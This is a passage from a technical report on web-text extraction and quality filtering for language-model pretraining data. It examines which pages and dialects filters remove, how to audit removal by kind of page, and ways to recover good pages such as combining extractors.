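The quality cutoff accounts for another part. If one version of a page scores just inside the top 11 percent and another just outside, a few leftover menu words could have made the difference. The cutoff may also vary between extractors, because each version of a page is ranked against other text from the same extractor. Li and colleagues don't report how far the rejected versions fell below the cutoff, so we can't tell how many narrowly missed it. A page that narrowly misses is still removed, but that doesn't mean the extractor seriously damaged it.

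On 26.7 percent of domains with at least 50 surviving pages, one extractor supplied at least 60 percent of those pages. Resiliparse had the largest overall share, about 43 percent of the three extractors' tokens. If each page came from an extractor at random in those overall proportions, one extractor would reach 60 percent on only about 1 in 100 domains with 50 pages, and on even fewer larger ones. Arbitrary choices between copies and small differences near a cutoff don't fit this pattern, because they should mostly average out over that many pages. More likely, an extractor handles a website's template well or badly, and the filters then accept or reject the site's pages in bulk.

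This makes it harder to compare extractors fairly. *Dripper* (2025) presents an extractor that uses a small language model. Its developers ran two extractions through the same filters, including the Gopher rules, and trained models on about 63 billion tokens from each. The paper attributes the better results from Dripper's text solely to extraction quality, but part of the gain may come from page selection, because the same filters can keep different pages when the extracted text differs. Training only on pages that survived with both extractors would help separate the two effects.

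### Yield with and without filters in Nemotron-CC

Su and colleagues measured how changes to extraction and filtering affected the yield from 13 crawls. They counted a document as high quality if FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave it a score of at least 3. The totals, in billions of tokens after deduplication, are:

| Extractor and filters | All tokens | High-quality tokens | High-quality share |
|---|---|---|---|
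| Trafilatura, filtered | 994 | 80 | 8.0% |
| jusText, filtered | 1,380 | 104 | 7.5% |
| jusText, unfiltered | 1,804 | 127 | 7.0% |

Switching from Trafilatura to jusText added 24 billion high-quality tokens, and dropping the filters added another 23 billion. Together, the changes raised the number of high-quality tokens by 57.4 percent. The share of high-quality text fell slightly at each step, so the gain came from keeping more text overall.

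Together, the C4 rules, the Gopher rules and a perplexity filter removed 18.1 percent of the tokens in jusText's output that the classifier labeled high-quality. They removed 23.9 percent of the rest of the output, so they were only slightly more likely to remove ordinary text than high-quality text.

That standard favours school-level material, so an advanced proof with a low score counts as ordinary text, and the 18.1 percent doesn't include its removal. jusText had also dropped most code and tables before the count began. The loss of valuable technical material could be much larger, but these figures don't measure it.

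The table also lacks a result for Trafilatura without filters, so we can't tell whether the filters account for part of jusText's advantage. They would if they removed a larger share of good text from Trafilatura's output than from jusText's.

Filters can also offset an extractor's advantage. Blu-WERP, which uses jusText, lost most of its early lead over DCLM's Resiliparse pipeline this way. In the FLUX paper, Gowtham and colleagues attribute the loss to Blu-WERP's strict document filters, which they say removed too much text and made the data less diverse. DCLM's filters may instead have removed the boilerplate that had been lowering the quality of Resiliparse's text. The two pipelines differ in both extractor and filters, so deciding between these explanations would require running each extractor with each set of filters.

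## Whose writing the filters remove

Filters can remove some people's writing more often than others'. A difference in removal rates doesn't prove that a filter treats a group unfairly, because the group's pages may cover different subjects or include more spam. To isolate the effect of dialect or background, a study would have to compare equally good texts on the same subject. Most published studies compare whole groups of pages instead.

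### Word lists

C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocompletions, according to Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They compared C4 with a version that skipped this step and found that the filter had removed 8 percent of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of tokens, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

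The dialect analysis used a model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The model estimates whether a text's wording is closer to African American, Hispanic-aligned or white-aligned English. African American English has its own grammar, which allows "he running" where mainstream English requires "he is running".

| Most likely variety | Documents removed (%) |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42 |
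| Hispanic-aligned English | 32 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2 |
| Other | 7.2 |

Many of the removed pages weren't obscene. The list includes the word "sex", so a single use of it can exclude a page of medical advice. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters, the largely sexual clusters held only 31 percent of the documents. Other clusters covered science, health, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues also read samples of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" sample and 36 percent of the "gay" sample to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

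The dialect figures are less certain, because the tweet model makes many mistakes on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that the model had assigned to that variety. The readers found features of it in 45 percent of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6 of being African American English, but in only 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42 percent figure therefore mixes real dialect with keyword spam, and the rate for real dialect alone could be higher or lower.

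The word list probably removes real dialect. Deas and colleagues used separate software to look for grammatical features of African American English, and every feature was rarer in the version of C4 with the list applied. The list doesn't test grammar, so the features were probably rarer because they often appear in casual writing, which also has more listed words. Some of the lost text was the kind the list was meant to catch. The readers judged 29 percent of the texts that remained with the list applied inappropriate for a model to generate, and the share was higher without the list, although they rarely agreed on which texts were inappropriate.

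In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same list and three other filters for harmful text on a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list flagged 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49 percent for cisgender people, and 61 percent for women, compared with 47 percent for men. Because these figures leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how likely a sentence about transgender people is to be flagged overall.

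Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones that the filters flagged. The true error rate may be lower, because the team oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. An earlier survey and test of harm filters, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), also found that the filters reduced harmful text but made vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

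### Classifiers that prefer edited prose

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality classifier on Wikipedia, books and popular web pages, most of them written or edited by professionals. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. They matched 968 schools to census and education data.

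Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools, urban counties, or areas with more graduates and more expensive homes, but each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, the share of graduates was 17 points higher, or the urban share of the population was 14 points higher. If one school has four times as many students as another, its county is 50 points more urban, and its area has 34 points more graduates and homes that cost four times as much, the regression predicts a gap of only about 9 points. The regression explains 14 percent of the variation between schools.

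Subject and length had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and doubling an article's length added 9 points. The main regression for schools does not control for either, so much of the advantage of wealthy urban schools could come from publishing longer articles or more articles about politics.

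The study has stronger evidence that the classifier's score is a poor measure of quality. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. They depended much more on the essay question, and a question about advertising raised the score by 67 points relative to the baseline question. The classifier also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets. But the team had no independent marks for the school articles, so the results can't show whether the low-scoring rural articles were as good as the urban ones.

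*AboutMe* covers a wider range of writers. Its researchers collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators and ran ten filters on one other page from each site. The table lists the occupations and social roles whose pages four classifiers removed most often when each dropped the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and those whose pages they kept most often when each kept only the top tenth. If a classifier's scores were unrelated to occupation or social role, every figure would be about 10 percent.

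| Good examples | Most removed | Most kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors, 33% | Correspondents, 38% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Home inspectors, 31% | Game developers, 43% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters, 25% | Correspondents, 32% |
| Wikipedia | Wedding planners, 21% | Laureates, 35% |

These preferences mostly follow subject matter. In a regression that included region, page length and whether the creator was a person or an organisation, many topics had stronger effects than the other characteristics. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower, but the relationship was weak.

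All the filters generally favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. This is evidence against the idea that filters simply penalise informal writing. Most of the filters also favoured individuals when pages on the same topic were compared, so *AboutMe* separates authorship from topic better than the school study does. However, nobody judged the quality of the removed pages.

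Deas and colleagues tested newer filters, including the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers. They took web texts that the tweet model confidently labelled as African American English and an equal number that it labelled as white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove texts from the first group. But those texts were shorter (510 words or tokens on average, against 785), and the readers had confirmed the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts labelled with this much confidence. The filters may have been correctly removing lists of search terms that the model had mislabelled.

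The exceptions fit this explanation. Two of the three filters that didn't score the white-aligned texts higher were trained on Wikipedia, and *AboutMe* found that its Wikipedia classifier tends to give pages about music high scores. A text full of rappers' names might score well for that reason. In a second experiment, most of the filters scored transcripts of African American speech higher than tweets and song lyrics, so genre matters too. That experiment didn't include mainstream English transcripts or lyrics for comparison.

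The same labels cover 0.03 percent of FineWeb but 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtyfold drop. It is hard to say how much of this drop is a loss, because an educational classifier is supposed to remove lyrics and keyword lists.

Newer classifiers for other languages may have a similar preference. Turki and colleagues drew their examples of bad text at random from web text they assumed was mostly boilerplate, "informal prose, or noise". They tested in French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, measuring average benchmark scores with no breakdown by dialect or author.

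A better test would change a page's dialect while keeping its content the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did something similar when they rewrote pages in Wikipedia style, which raised the pages' scores. Nobody seems to have tried this with dialect, although speakers of a dialect could translate a few hundred good pages into it and check that the meaning was unchanged.

### Language identifiers

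Filtering can also remove a page because the software doesn't recognise its language. A language identifier was among the filters that gave lower scores to African American English in Deas and colleagues' test. A strict threshold such as C4's removes more low-scoring pages than a looser one such as FineWeb's.

*AboutMe* found a similar problem with English pages from Asia. One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Subject matter partly explains this, since 29 percent of the East Asian sites belonged to a low-scoring group about industrial products and equipment. But pages from Asia still had the lowest scores on all four identifiers after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

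The researchers read the passages that the identifiers had marked as non-English. Some were English text with many foreign names, which the identifiers had misclassified. Others were in another language, on pages that mixed languages or repeated their content in translation, and whether filters should remove these depends on whether the developers want multilingual pages. The study probably understates the loss, because it included only pages that another identifier had already scored above 0.5 for English. It found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its GDP.

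Pages in languages with little text online are at particular risk of removal. *CHALIS* (2026) reports that mistaking such a language for a more prominent relative is among the most frequent errors in web corpora. Some sentences are correct in both languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") in Czech and Slovak. Other errors are harder to explain, such as the language identifier in *ConLID* (2025) mistaking Chimborazo Highland Quichua, a language of Ecuador, for 15 different languages.

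Rarity makes the opposite error costly as well. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual version of FineWeb, gives the share of pages labelled as a language that really are in it:

```
precision = x × recall / (x × recall + (1 − x) × f)
```

Here *x* is the language's share of the crawl, recall is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and *f* is the share of other pages that the identifier mislabels as that language. Suppose one page in 100,000 is in the language, and the identifier finds 90 percent of those pages and mislabels one in 10,000 of the others. Precision is then about 8 percent, so more than nine in ten of the labelled pages are in some other language.

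Stricter tests can clean up such a collection, but they also remove genuine pages. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) found that combining language identifiers improved precision but substantially reduced coverage of low-resource languages. Identifiers are getting better at distinguishing closely related languages. *What Language is This?* (2026) raised the F1 score on one test of dialects and related languages from 0.53 to 0.72, which still leaves many errors.

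### Stop-word lists

jusText and the Gopher rules both look for common words, so they need a suitable list for each language. With an English list, jusText would find almost no stop words in a Finnish article and would label its long paragraphs as boilerplate. A Finnish list would help, but the thresholds might still be too high, because Finnish often uses word endings where English uses separate words such as "in" and "of".

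Non-standard spelling can cause the same problem within English. Deas and colleagues quote texts that spell "that" as "dat" and "with" as "wit". The eight words on the Gopher list include both standard spellings, but "dat" and "wit" wouldn't count. A long page would probably contain two listed words anyway, so short posts and lyrics are at greater risk. None of these studies counts the pages lost this way.

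### Effects on trained models

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared models trained on data filtered for toxicity with a standard model. The standard model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412 (lower is better). Filtering worsened predictions for both, but more for text about women. Among ethnic groups, it worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans. Differences in how hard each group's text is to predict can't explain these results, because all the models were tested on the same documents.

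*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern with other methods of making a model less toxic, some of which act only while it generates text. The methods disproportionately raised perplexity on African American English and on text that mentioned minority identities.

No published study seems to have traced how a quality filter's removal of a particular group's writing affects a model's behaviour. The closest recent evidence concerns regional knowledge. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring tenth of text in each language. With a multilingual version of FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the model scored 38.2 on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, compared with 38.0 without any quality classifier, so strict filtering evidently did no measurable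 harm on this test.

The classifier's training data did seem to affect scores on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge. The model scored 61.6 when the classifier was trained on many languages and 59.3 when it was trained only on English. The published CulturalBench results don't include a model trained without a quality classifier, so we can't tell from them whether filtering helped or hurt. The experiment also changed only the last 63 billion tokens of training, after 9.5 trillion tokens of other data, so a large effect in either direction was unlikely.

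Strict filtering can also raise average scores in a language with less text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained for several passes on a small, high-quality selection did better than those trained for one pass on a larger mixture. But some users can be worse off even when the average rises. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study of models trained on images and captions, in which keeping only English captions improved scores on Western-centric benchmarks but reduced cultural understanding and performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

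## Auditing filters: measuring what is removed by kind of page

A filter audit should measure how many good pages of each kind the filters remove and identify which filter removes them. It can reuse the samples from the extraction audit. The auditors record every filter's result for every page, compare survival rates across kinds of page, test pages known to be good, read some of the rejected pages, and check whether the same page gets the same result in two different forms.

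### Tag first, delete later

A production pipeline usually stops testing a page at the first rule it fails, which saves computing time but leaves no record of what the other rules would have done. For the audit, every filter should run on every page and record whether the page passes, without deleting anything. It should also store the measured value. The Gopher rule on words containing a letter rejects both a page at 79 percent and a page at 12 percent, but only the first would pass after a small change to the threshold.

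Some steps edit the text instead of rejecting the page. Later filters should run on the edited text, as they would in production. Auditors should also keep the original text so they can check whether the editing caused a rejection. Duplicates need a separate tag, because removing a spare copy loses nothing.

The second version of *RedPajama* (2024) lets users audit filters across a whole corpus. It has 113 billion documents in five languages from 84 crawls. Each document comes with the measurements used by the C4, Gopher and RefinedWeb filters, so users can apply any of those filters to the same pages and compare the results. However, the text comes from WET files, so the corpus is poorly suited to studying equations and tables. Reflection also attached measurements to 97 billion documents before filtering. These measurements include the share of curly brackets, the share of words without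 a letter, and separate scores for mathematics, code and science.

### Why removal tables mislead

The numbers in most published removal tables, like those in the Olmo 3 funnel, depend on the order in which the rules run. If rules A and B each catch 30 of 100 documents, and 20 documents fail both, the table will show 30 removals for whichever rule runs first and 10 for the other.

| Count | Rule A | Rule B |
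|---|---|---|
| Removed, with A first | 30 | 10 |
| Removed, with B first | 10 | 30 |
| Fail this rule | 30 | 30 |
| Fail only this rule | 10 | 10 |

Dropping A would recover only 10 of the 30 documents in the first row, because B still catches the other 20. The last row shows this count, but calculating it requires every rule's verdict on every document. When many rules overlap, few pages may fail only one of them, so it also helps to test dropping related rules together.

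Gowtham and colleagues published an unusually detailed table of what their FLUX pipeline removed from 10,000 WARC files. The last column below is calculated from their token counts.

| Filter, in order | Tokens removed (billions) | Share of original input (%) | Share of tokens reaching the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English filter | 344.0 | 80.96 | 81.0 |
| Gopher quality rules | 5.8 | 1.37 | 7.2 |
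| Character ratios | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Gopher repetition rules | 19.4 | 4.57 | 26.0 |
| Stop words and brackets | 3.8 | 0.90 | 6.9 |
| Line cleaning | 1.4 | 0.32 | 2.6 |
| Pages that lost too many words in cleaning | 3.0 | 0.70 | 6.0 |

The repetition rules look mild as a share of the original input, but they removed about a quarter of the tokens that reached them.

The character-ratio filter, which rejects a page if, for example, more than 25 percent of its characters are neither letters nor digits, has few removals recorded under its name, partly because it ran after the Gopher quality rules. The Gopher letter rule alone had already removed 2.4 million documents, many of them presumably full of symbols, and the character-ratio filter would have removed some of these if it had run first. Order also affects the counts within the Gopher group, because the program stops at the first of seven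 tests that a page fails. The minimum-length rule accounts for 9.0 million of the group's 12.6 million removed documents, but some of those may also have failed the letter rule.

The last two rows could hide a loss of programming pages. To remove stray scripts, FLUX deletes lines that start with code such as `function(`, `const` or `let`. It then rejects any page that lost more than 5 percent of its words during line cleaning. In a JavaScript tutorial of 1,000 words, 51 words on such lines would be enough to remove the page. The 5 percent rule removed 6.5 million documents, but the table doesn't break them down by the type of line that caused the rejection. Four of the eleven line rules, including the one for scripts, don't have their own row.

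The table's token counts also don't add up. Subtracting every listed removal from the 424.9 billion input tokens leaves 47.0 billion, but the published result is 37.6 billion. The unexplained difference of 9.4 billion tokens is a quarter the size of the final corpus, so the percentages for the later filters are only approximate.

Even a perfect table of this type wouldn't show whether the 19.4 billion tokens removed for repetition were mostly spam or included many proofs. Gowtham and colleagues labeled pages by topic and format, but only in the finished corpus. The Olmo 3 funnel has no breakdown by kind of page either.

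### Survival by kind of page

Reflection is an exception. Its rule-based filters removed 63.0 percent of tokens overall: 68.3 percent of general English text, 45.1 percent of mathematics, 17.9 percent of code and 15.4 percent of science. General English made up 89 percent of the pool, so the overall figure is a poor guide to the other three groups. But each group had its own rules, so we can't tell from these figures how a single filter treats different kinds of page.

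Auditors need a consistent set of labels to compare how a filter treats different kinds of page. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) introduced WebOrganizer in *Organize the Web*. This public tool gives each page one of 24 topics, such as health or software development, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or product page. The team had Llama 3.1 405B label a sample of pages, then trained two small classifiers to reproduce its labels.

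They labelled a pool of 200 billion tokens and selected the 30 billion that scored highest with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, then did the same with DCLM's. They published each topic's and format's share of the text before and after selection. Each classifier kept 15 percent of the pool, so the shares can be converted into survival rates:

```
survival rate = 0.15 × share after / share before
```

| Topic or format | FineWeb-Edu survival (%) | DCLM survival (%) |
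|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 58 | 31 |
| Software development | 24 | 33 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 63 | 29 |
| Academic writing | 54 | 27 |
| Software documentation | 40 | 42 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 23 | 48 |
| Structured data, such as tables | 20 | 14 |
| Comment sections | 8 | 22 |
| Product pages | 5 | 4 |

FineWeb-Edu's classifier removed nearly half of the academic writing, even though academic writing's share of the text rose from 2.7 to 9.7 percent. A rising share shows only that a kind of page lost a smaller fraction of its text than average.

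A low survival rate doesn't prove that the removed pages were bad. Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages that matched the mixture of topics and formats each classifier had selected. This mixture alone reproduced 84 percent of the improvement in average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 35 percent of that from the DCLM classifier. FineWeb-Edu's benefit therefore comes more from favouring certain kinds of page than from picking the best pages within each kind. When the team set the mixture separately and used the classifier only to rank pages of the same kind, the average score rose from 54.2 to 56.2. They had tuned that mixture for two of the nine tests in the average, so part of the gain may be specific to those tests.

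WebOrganizer includes mathematics in its science and technology topic, so a filter could remove most equations while the topic's share of the data grew. The survival rates above also don't count anything that RefinedWeb's rules had already removed from the pool. Auditors of technical pages should start from unfiltered text and use the raw HTML to add their own labels for equations, code and tables.

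The labels contain errors too. On pages where Llama was at least 75 percent confident, the small classifiers matched its topic label 93.5 percent of the time and its format label 91.8 percent of the time. For the hardest format, they matched only 80.5 percent of the time. Shuffling the order of the options and examples in the prompt changed 2 to 3 percent of Llama's labels.

Comparing the distribution of scores within each kind of page can show why a cutoff removes more of some kinds than others. IBM's *GneissWeb* measured readability by adding the number of words and short words (up to three characters), then dividing by the number of sentences. A higher score means harder text. Pages about science, education, technology and medicine tended to score higher, so a single cutoff would have removed more of them. Equations can raise a page's score even if the prose is clear, because they add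 many short "words" without ending a sentence.

### Testing pages known to be good

Overall survival rates combine good and bad pages, so a quick way to check whether filters remove good ones is to collect a few thousand pages from trusted sources, such as open textbooks, university course notes and official software documentation, and run every filter on them. In a test like this, Reflection found that the Gopher rules would remove 80 to 88 percent of its curated technical tokens. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses a related measure, domain recall, to test how well its labels recover websites known to be valuable.

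The trusted pages shouldn't include any pages used to train the filters, which often rules out Wikipedia. The auditors should also check the pipeline's list of blocked addresses, because a missing Wikipedia page may have been excluded on purpose. RefinedWeb's list blocks sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub so that developers can add them separately. Wettig and colleagues left that list out of their own pipeline.

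A set of obvious spam is useful for comparison. A filter that keeps 60 percent of trusted pages might be acceptable if it keeps 2 percent of the spam, but not if it keeps 55 percent of it. Filters will probably keep a larger share of trusted pages than of good pages in general, because well-known sites tend to have cleaner formatting than a lecturer's old course page.

### Reading the rejects

For ordinary pages, someone who knows the subject has to read a random sample. Other readers may not be able to tell a terse, correct proof from nonsense, and they may share the filter's bias toward smooth prose. The sample should mix rejected and accepted pages without showing which are which, and the reader should see both the extracted text and the original of each page. If a rejected page is good but its extracted text is useless, the rejection was reasonable and the extractor needs fixing.

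Reading accepted pages as well makes it possible to calculate the share of good pages lost. Suppose the filters reject 1 million mathematical pages and keep 500,000. Experts judge 30 percent of the rejected sample and 80 percent of the accepted sample to be good. The filters have then removed about 300,000 good pages and kept 400,000:

```
300,000 / (300,000 + 400,000) = 0.43
```

Of the pages the filters reject, 70 percent should be rejected, but the filters also remove 43 percent of the good mathematics. A sample of a few hundred pages of each kind is enough for a rough estimate, with the same margins of error as in the extraction audit.

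If time is short, the readers should start with pages that fail only one rule, since changing that rule would bring them back.

### Running the same page through twice

Another test keeps the content of a page the same and changes its form. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did this by rewriting pages in Wikipedia style. It is cheaper to run two extractors on the same HTML and pass both versions through the filters. For 1,000 mathematical pages, the results might be:

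| | Trafilatura version passes | Trafilatura version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Resiliparse version passes** | 300 | 120 |
| **Resiliparse version fails** | 80 | 500 |

The survival rates differ by only four percentage points, 42 percent for Resiliparse and 38 percent for Trafilatura, but the filter's decision changed with the extractor on 200 pages, or one in five. The stored measurements will show which rules caused the changes.

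Deduplication should be off during this test, and the quality classifier should use a fixed score as its cutoff, so that whether a page passes doesn't depend on the other pages. The test should also count changes in both directions. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's figure of 6 percent covers only pages that newly passed, so it doesn't show how many good scores fell after rewriting.

A changed verdict can be correct if one extractor damaged the page, so someone should read some of the 200 pages before the team blames the filters.

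### Filter efficiency and Beam's rule search

Human readers can find bad rules, but they can't compare thousands of possible replacements. When Reflection developed the filters for Beam, it had a language model score thousands of random pages in each subject group from 0 to 4. It then rated each possible filter by its efficiency:

```
efficiency = (mean score of kept tokens − mean score of all tokens)
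             / share of tokens removed
```

If a filter raises the mean score from 1.5 to 1.8 by removing 40 percent of the tokens, its efficiency is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

The efficiency equals the mean score of the kept tokens minus the mean score of the removed tokens, because the mean score of all tokens is a weighted average of those two means. In the example, the removed tokens must average 1.05, so the difference is 1.8 − 1.05 = 0.75, the same value the formula gives.

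A rule that removes only a handful of terrible pages can have a very high efficiency and make almost no difference to the corpus, so developers also need to check how much it removes. The average can also hide good pages. Of every 40 tokens removed in the example, 30 could have a mean score of 0.4 and the other 10 a mean score of 3.0. Those 10 would be much better than the typical kept token, but the efficiency would still be 0.75. Calculating efficiency separately for equations, code and tables would reveal some of these losses.

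Reflection used efficiency to search for rules in each group. It started with basic limits on document length and mean word length. A program then tried rules with one or two conditions at many thresholds and calculated each rule's efficiency on the remaining pages. The team inspected what the leading candidates would remove and keep, then chose one, sometimes adjusting the threshold or picking a lower-ranked rule. It applied the chosen rule, recalculated the efficiencies on the pages that were left, and repeated the process until further removal no longer seemed worthwhile.

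Because the scores are recalculated after every choice, a rule gets no credit for pages that an earlier rule has already removed. The final set still depends on the order of the choices, because a different first choice would have changed all the later scores.

The bigger problem is that a language model judges quality. If it scores every page too high by the same amount, the error cancels out when the mean score of the removed pages is subtracted from that of the kept pages. A model that underrates a particular kind of page is much more dangerous. Suppose it gives data tables a 1 where experts would give them a 3, and both give everything else a 2. A rule that removes only the tables has an efficiency of 1 by the model's scores and −1 by the experts' scores, so the search would favour a rule that removes the best pages.

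Reflection's inspection step could catch such a mistake if the people reading the pages know the subject. The company reports that a judge it built for general web quality agreed well with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.82). But that test used a small set of pages chosen because their quality was unambiguous, so agreement on an unpolished proof or a bare table could be much lower. A team using this method should have experts score a few hundred pages of each kind without seeing the judge's scores, then recalculate the efficiency of the most important rules.

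### What outsiders can check

If a corpus is public and lists its web addresses, outsiders can measure how many of a trusted website's pages were kept. They can count the site's pages in Common Crawl's index for the relevant crawls and see how many are in the corpus. This comparison measures the whole pipeline, so a page could be missing because of a filter, deduplication or random sampling. If the developers have published their code, outsiders can fetch the missing pages from the WARC files and run each step on them to find the cause.

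Auditors who don't have the filtering code can still apply WebOrganizer's labels to the filtered corpus and to a less filtered one, then compare the proportions of each kind of page. A large difference would suggest which kinds of page to examine, although different crawls and extractors could also explain it.

When developers release only the model, the evidence of what their filters removed is much weaker. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Hayase and colleagues that estimates a private training mixture from the model's tokenizer. Many tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, so the order of the merges reflects the text the developers used. That order can suggest roughly how much of the text was code or in a particular language. But developers can train the tokenizer and the model on different mixtures, and the merges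 don't show which individual pages a filter rejected.

Outsiders can also test how well a model predicts different kinds of text, if they have access to its token probabilities. The results can vary greatly with the filter. *RedPajama* compares two equal-sized models trained on the same deduplicated crawl, one filtered with the Gopher rules and the other with the C4 rules. Their average benchmark scores were close, at 37.6 and 36.8, but on Paloma, a test set drawn from many different sources, the first had a perplexity of 34.5 and the second 56.9. Outsiders cannot train a version of a closed model that differs only in its filter, so high perplexity on mathematics could just as easily come from a smaller model or less training as from filtering.

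## Recovering good pages without readmitting noise

The simplest way to recover good pages is to loosen the filter that removes them, but this also readmits pages that the filter correctly removed. Li and colleagues loosened the DCLM classifier's threshold on text extracted with Resiliparse, keeping the top-scoring 18 percent instead of the top 11 percent. This raised the yield from 386 to 650 billion tokens, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger set scored 47.4 on MMLU, compared with 52.9 for one trained on the smaller set.

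It is usually better to change the pipeline only for the pages that an audit shows it handles badly. If the extractor damaged those pages, the first step is to extract them again, because no filter setting can restore a missing equation. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did this for mathematics, using Lynx and a language model. The other remedies change which pages the filters keep.

### Combining extractors

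If an audit finds good pages that pass the filters with one extractor but fail with another, a team can run several extractors and keep every page that passes with any of them. Li and colleagues did this with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText. When more than one version of a page passed, they kept one, either at random or by a fixed order of preference (Resiliparse, then Trafilatura, then jusText). These are the results with the fixed order, for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens:

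| Text kept | Tokens (billions) | Language tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse, top 11% | 386 | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| Resiliparse, top 15% | 540 | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| Resiliparse, top 18% | 650 | 47.1 | 47.4 |
| All three, top 11% | 565 | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three, top 11% of Resiliparse and 15% of the others | 662 | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The largest combined set has 71 percent more tokens than the original and scores about the same on the language tests. Its MMLU score is 2.1 points lower, so the extra text may have hurt performance, but loosening Resiliparse's cutoff to reach a similar size lowered the score by 5.5 points. At around 550 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. The evidence for combining extractors therefore comes mainly from the largest sets, each tested with only one training run.

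Extra text helps most when a team would otherwise have to repeat what it has. In another test, the researchers trained one-billion-parameter models for five times the usual length on samples of different sizes. With the smallest sample, a quarter of the pool, the model trained on Resiliparse text made 15 passes over its data and scored 30.8, while the model trained on the largest combined set made only 8.7 passes and scored 33.5. With the full pool, the two models made just 3.6 and 2.1 passes, and their scores were almost equal, at 33.9 and 33.8 respectively.

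Combining the sets brings back some duplicates, and a second deduplication reduces the gain from 71 to 58 percent. The second deduplication had an inconsistent effect on scores, though much of the variation is probably noise. For 7-billion-parameter models with half as much training, it raised the score from 41.3 to 44.1 when the team chose versions at random but lowered it from 43.1 to 41.8 when they used the fixed order.

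A more serious problem for technical pages is that the damaged version may be the one that passes. If a tutorial fails the filter with its code intact but passes after jusText drops the code, the combined set will include it without the code. A team could use the combined results only to choose pages, then take the text from whichever extractor preserved the most equations, code and tables. Li and colleagues didn't test this approach.

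Running more extractors also takes time. Trafilatura took seven times as long as Resiliparse when Gowtham and colleagues timed them, so running both would take eight times as long as running Resiliparse alone. Running the second extractor only on websites where the first one often fails saves time. Li and colleagues warn that better coverage may capture more personal information, copyrighted material and harmful text, so the team should run its privacy and safety filters on the combined set.

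### Sorting pages by subject before filtering

A team can separate technical pages from the rest before applying filtering rules designed for prose, which those pages can fail. Reflection did this for Beam with three small classifiers, one each for mathematics, code and STEM. The pipeline checks the mathematics score first and classifies the page as mathematics if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it checks code, then STEM. A numerical methods tutorial with both equations and code therefore goes to mathematics if its mathematics score passes the threshold, even if its code score is higher. A language identifier divides the remaining pages into English and other languages.

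Each group then has its own deduplication and rules. These are the tokens left after each step, in trillions:

| Group | Sorted | Deduplicated | After rules | After classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.862 | 0.552 | 0.303 | No classifier filter |
| Code | 2.422 | 1.167 | 0.958 | 0.458 |
| STEM | 6.913 | 3.992 | 3.376 | 2.291 |
| General English | 100.815 | 46.956 | 14.868 | 6.691 |

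The filters kept 55 percent of the deduplicated tokens in mathematics, 39 percent in code, 57 percent in STEM and 14 percent in general English. The final code filter removed only pages that both met a rule's conditions and had a low quality score, so it didn't remove a page for an odd format alone.

The benefit depends on accurate sorting. A mathematical page that all three classifiers miss goes to general English, where the filters are much harsher. Suppose the sorting finds 80 percent of the mathematics. If the pages it misses survive at the general English rate, the overall survival rate for mathematics is:

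```
0.80 × 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.47
```

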